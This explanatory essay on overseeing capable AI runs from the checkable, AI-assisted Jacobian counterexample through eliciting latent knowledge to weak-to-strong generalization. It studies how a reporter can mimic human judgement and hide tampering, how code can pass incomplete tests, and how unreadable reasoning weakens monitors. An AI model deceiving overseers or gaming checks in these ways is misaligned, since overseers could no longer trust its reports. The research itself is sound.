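Some results are easy to check even if nobody could have found them. The best recent example is a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old and famous problem in algebra. The conjecture concerns maps that turn n complex numbers into n complex numbers by addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches space near each point. If it is never zero, inputs that are close together never give the same output, and the conjecture said that inputs far apart never do either.

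Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, sets out a map that Claude Fable, an AI model made by Anthropic, helped to find. It takes the numbers x, y and z to

(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, so the condition holds. Yet three different inputs, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), all give (−1/4, 0, 0). A reader can confirm this by hand. For example, the last line gives 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0 for the second input. The conjecture is therefore false in three dimensions, and so in all higher ones, but it remains open in two.

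Finding the map was harder. The determinant of a map like this could have had more than 1,300 terms besides the constant, and all of them had to cancel. (The post gives 1,299, but its formula comes to 1,329.) Tao thinks a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it.

Software can do the checking too. Levent Alpöge announced the map on July 20, 2026, crediting Akhil Mathew with prompting the question. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports that people published verifications the same day in Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed logical rules. Ramos and colleagues independently verified the map in Isabelle, a similar program. Nobody had to trust Fable or know how it reached the map. If training had rewarded Fable only for steps that mathematicians found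 natural, it might never have produced a map that looked so arbitrary.

Such a check doesn't supply an explanation. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, in *Jacobian Conjecture*, point out that the counterexample came without one. They explain why certain combinations of x, y and z appear in it, but not why their coefficients have the values they do.

Tao gives a fuller account, based on multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. A cubic with three different linear factors L₁, L₂ and L₃ is the product of three different pairs: L₁ and L₂L₃, L₂ and L₁L₃, and L₃ and L₁L₂. A small change to one pair can't turn it into another, because the root of the linear part stays well away from the roots of the quadratic part. This produces a map with the right behaviour, but on a curved space of pairs. With a suitable slice, that space is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao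 can verify this equivalence by calculation but doesn't have a completely satisfactory geometric explanation.

Some mathematicians regard this kind of explanation as the point of their work. In *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, Harris (2026) describes the primary goal of mathematics as expanding human understanding, and reports mathematicians' worry that publicity about AI's results misrepresents that goal. Harris also co-wrote the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which calls for action on the challenges AI poses for mathematical research and is endorsed by the International Mathematical Union.

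Harris's point is about the purpose of mathematics, so it isn't an argument against trusting results that have been checked. The counterexample will stay correct whether or not anyone understands it. Understanding has a more practical use in medicine, because a diagnostic feature can work at ten hospitals and fail at the eleventh, and knowing why it works is often the best way to predict where it won't.

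Most tasks also lack a check as complete as this one. A counterexample settles the question because the conjecture defines exactly what counts as one. Few people can state exactly what they want from a medical recommendation, or from a million lines of code. In the programming experiment with MONA, the check was incomplete, and the poor programs passed every test they were given. Lean has a milder version of this problem, because it checks a proof of the statement someone typed in, and a person still has to confirm that the statement is the intended one.

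Partial checks, such as randomised trials, are still very useful, but they are slower and less conclusive than a calculation, and they cover only the conditions someone thought to test.

### Getting the system to report what it knows

Overseers can ask a system about something it has worked out that they can't see, but Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain in *Eliciting latent knowledge* why it is hard to train a system to answer honestly. In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes a possible series of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. People watch the predicted video and prefer actions after which the diamond still appears to be in place. But some actions are too complicated for them to follow, and might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera.

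The predictor must in some sense represent the tampering, or it couldn't predict what the camera would show afterwards. So the developers add a second part, the reporter, which has access to the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on simple cases in which people are sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that could result:

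- A direct translator works out what the predictor's calculations imply about the diamond and puts that into human terms.
- A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and says that.

In the simple cases, the direct translator and the human simulator both give the right answer every time, so rewarding correct answers doesn't favor either one. When the tampering is too subtle for people to notice, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe.

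Labelling mistakes make this problem worse. Suppose people label 1,000 videos and make systematic errors on 10 of them. The direct translator gives the correct answer for those 10 and scores 99%, while the human simulator reproduces the errors and scores 100%. Training on human judgement then favours the human simulator, which only reports what people would have believed anyway.

In the knee study, the researchers could avoid copying radiologists' judgement by training on a better label, patients' reported pain. The vault's owners can't do the same because they have no reliable label for the hard cases.

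Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, put the argument on a mathematical footing. They call an answer y honest if the system itself considers it the most probable one:

Pr(Y = y | what the system observes) ≥ Pr(Y = ŷ | what the system observes), for every other answer ŷ

The probabilities here come from the system's own model of the world, so an honest answer can be wrong. The researchers prove two results about systems that perform as well as possible under the training feedback. If the evaluator makes mistakes that a system can learn to predict, every such system will be dishonest, because matching the evaluator scores higher than answering honestly. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training based only on behaviour may produce either an honest system or a simulator of the evaluator, and the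 feedback doesn't determine which.

The second result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It rules out a guarantee of honesty, but it doesn't show that dishonesty is likely. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that a reporter would most naturally learn direct translation, since the predictor has already done the hard part. But plausibility isn't enough for them, because they are looking for methods that work even in the worst case.

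One way to break the tie is to reward some property that only the honest reporter has. *ELK prize results*, from a contest run by the Alignment Research Center, describes such proposals. A human simulator says the diamond is there whenever the video shows it, while a direct translator sometimes says yes and sometimes no for the same video. Training could therefore reward reporters whose answers vary more. But a reporter could also earn this reward by making its answers partly random.

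Another way is to use interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, so that training and testing no longer depend on behaviour alone. The field's goals have recently narrowed. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's team used to aim mainly for a full account of a model's mechanisms, and now concentrates on safety work that should be useful within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

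A full account of a model's internal activity has proved difficult to obtain, but translating that activity into text is going better. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, though according to Lindsey they are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe one of these techniques, a "lens" that reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its calculations. They report, as a preliminary result, that an improved version more reliably finds the intermediate ideas a model uses in its reasoning.

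The need for such tools is growing because people can learn less from what models write. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Requiring readable steps therefore gives an overseer less assurance than it did when models needed those steps to reach the answer.

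Knowledge that humans lack poses a further obstacle. Friedl and colleagues assume that the system and its developers describe the world with the same variables, and they say that honesty is hard even to define unless they do. Overseers have no name for a lung texture that nobody has described, and a lens that reads out words may not have one either.

The overseer may not need a description of the feature. The vault's owner only has to learn that the video is misleading, not how the thief managed it. Similarly, a radiologist could ask whether a prediction depends on the patient's body or on traces of the equipment. People already understand both ideas, so an honest answer would separate many valid features from shortcuts without anyone having to describe the texture. But developers should be wary of training a model to give reassuring answers to that question, because rewarding attributions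 for looking right has sometimes changed the attributions more than the model.

### Relying on a strong model to outgrow its supervisor

The remaining hope is that a strong model, given imperfect labels, will pick up what its supervisor meant and not copy the supervisor's mistakes. Researchers can't yet test this with people supervising a system far beyond them in every field. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested it with a small language model in the place of the person:

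1. They trained a small model on correct labels, then had it label new examples. Its accuracy is the weak performance.
2. They trained a much larger model on the small model's labels, mistakes included. Its accuracy is the weak-to-strong performance.
3. They trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling.

The performance gap recovered, or PGR, is the share of the possible improvement that the larger model achieves. Later work such as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses the same formula:

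PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

If the small model is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 90%, and the larger model reaches 75%, the PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the larger model does no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it reaches the ceiling despite the weak labels.

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family whose training compute differed by up to seven orders of magnitude. The larger model nearly always beat its supervisor, but the margin depended on the task. On 22 sets of language questions, covering topics such as ethics, sentiment and common sense, the largest models often recovered more than half of the performance gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the weakest supervisors, but could recover more than 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. Results were worst for predicting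 which of two chatbot answers people prefer, where students usually recovered about 10%. This is discouraging because developers use such predictions to train models to behave well.

Simple changes helped on some tasks. For the language questions, the researchers added a term to the loss that strengthens the larger model's confidence in its own answers, even when they contradict the weak labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median PGR rose from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. In the example above, that would raise accuracy from 67.5% to 84%. For chess, training in stages worked better, with each model labelling examples for a slightly larger one.

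The confidence term works when the strong model's predictions are better than its supervisor's. But a model can be just as confident about a shortcut. If it has learned to treat a side marker as a sign of good health, strengthening its confidence will reinforce that shortcut too. The method therefore needs a model whose earlier training has steered it towards valid features.

When the gap between the models was large, the larger model's accuracy often rose and then fell during its first pass through the weak labels, because it had begun to learn the supervisor's mistakes. On the language questions, stopping at the best moment would have added 15 points to the PGR, but finding that moment requires correct labels, and an overseer who had those wouldn't need the method. Encouragingly, the larger models copied fewer of their supervisor's mistakes than the smaller ones did.

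Later theory supports much of this. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on the strong model's error that depend mainly on the quality of its teacher and the goal used in training. It also warns against training for too long. For tasks that involve predicting a quantity, it proves that under certain assumptions the strong model's error is lower than its teacher's by at least the amount they disagree. If the teacher's error is 0.30 and the disagreement is 0.10, the strong model's error is at most 0.20. If the two agree about everything, the strong model gains nothing. The result depends heavily on the assumptions, because a strong model can also disagree with its teacher by making new mistakes.

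The evidence is less reassuring about very large gaps. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) reports a test on images in which the PGR fell steadily as the supervisor got weaker relative to the student. The language questions had shown no such decline, so it isn't clear which pattern would hold for people and a much more capable system. The 2026 proof by Friedl and colleagues also applies here. A model trained on labels for simple code might learn to say whether code is correct, or whether an engineer would think so, and the two answers differ when the code has bugs that the engineer can't find.

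Burns and colleagues give two reasons why their results may be too optimistic. First, a future model will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, so it may imitate a human supervisor more easily than the models in their study imitated a smaller model. Second, their models had learned from text containing many good human answers to the kinds of questions tested, so the weak labels only had to bring out knowledge that humans had already written down. Knowledge that humans lack might be harder to bring out, because the model would never have seen anyone express it.

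Their students also received labels without reasons, so they were free to reach the supervisor's answers from better evidence. Rationale supervision would take away some of that freedom by pushing the student towards the evidence the weak supervisor used. This need not harm the student. Marks from people who could barely tell real faces from synthetic ones still improved the networks trained on them, probably because they kept the networks from relying on worse evidence. Researchers could measure the effect with the same three-step experiment by training one strong model on a weak supervisor's labels and another on its labels and rationales, then comparing the PGR on familiar and on shifted data.
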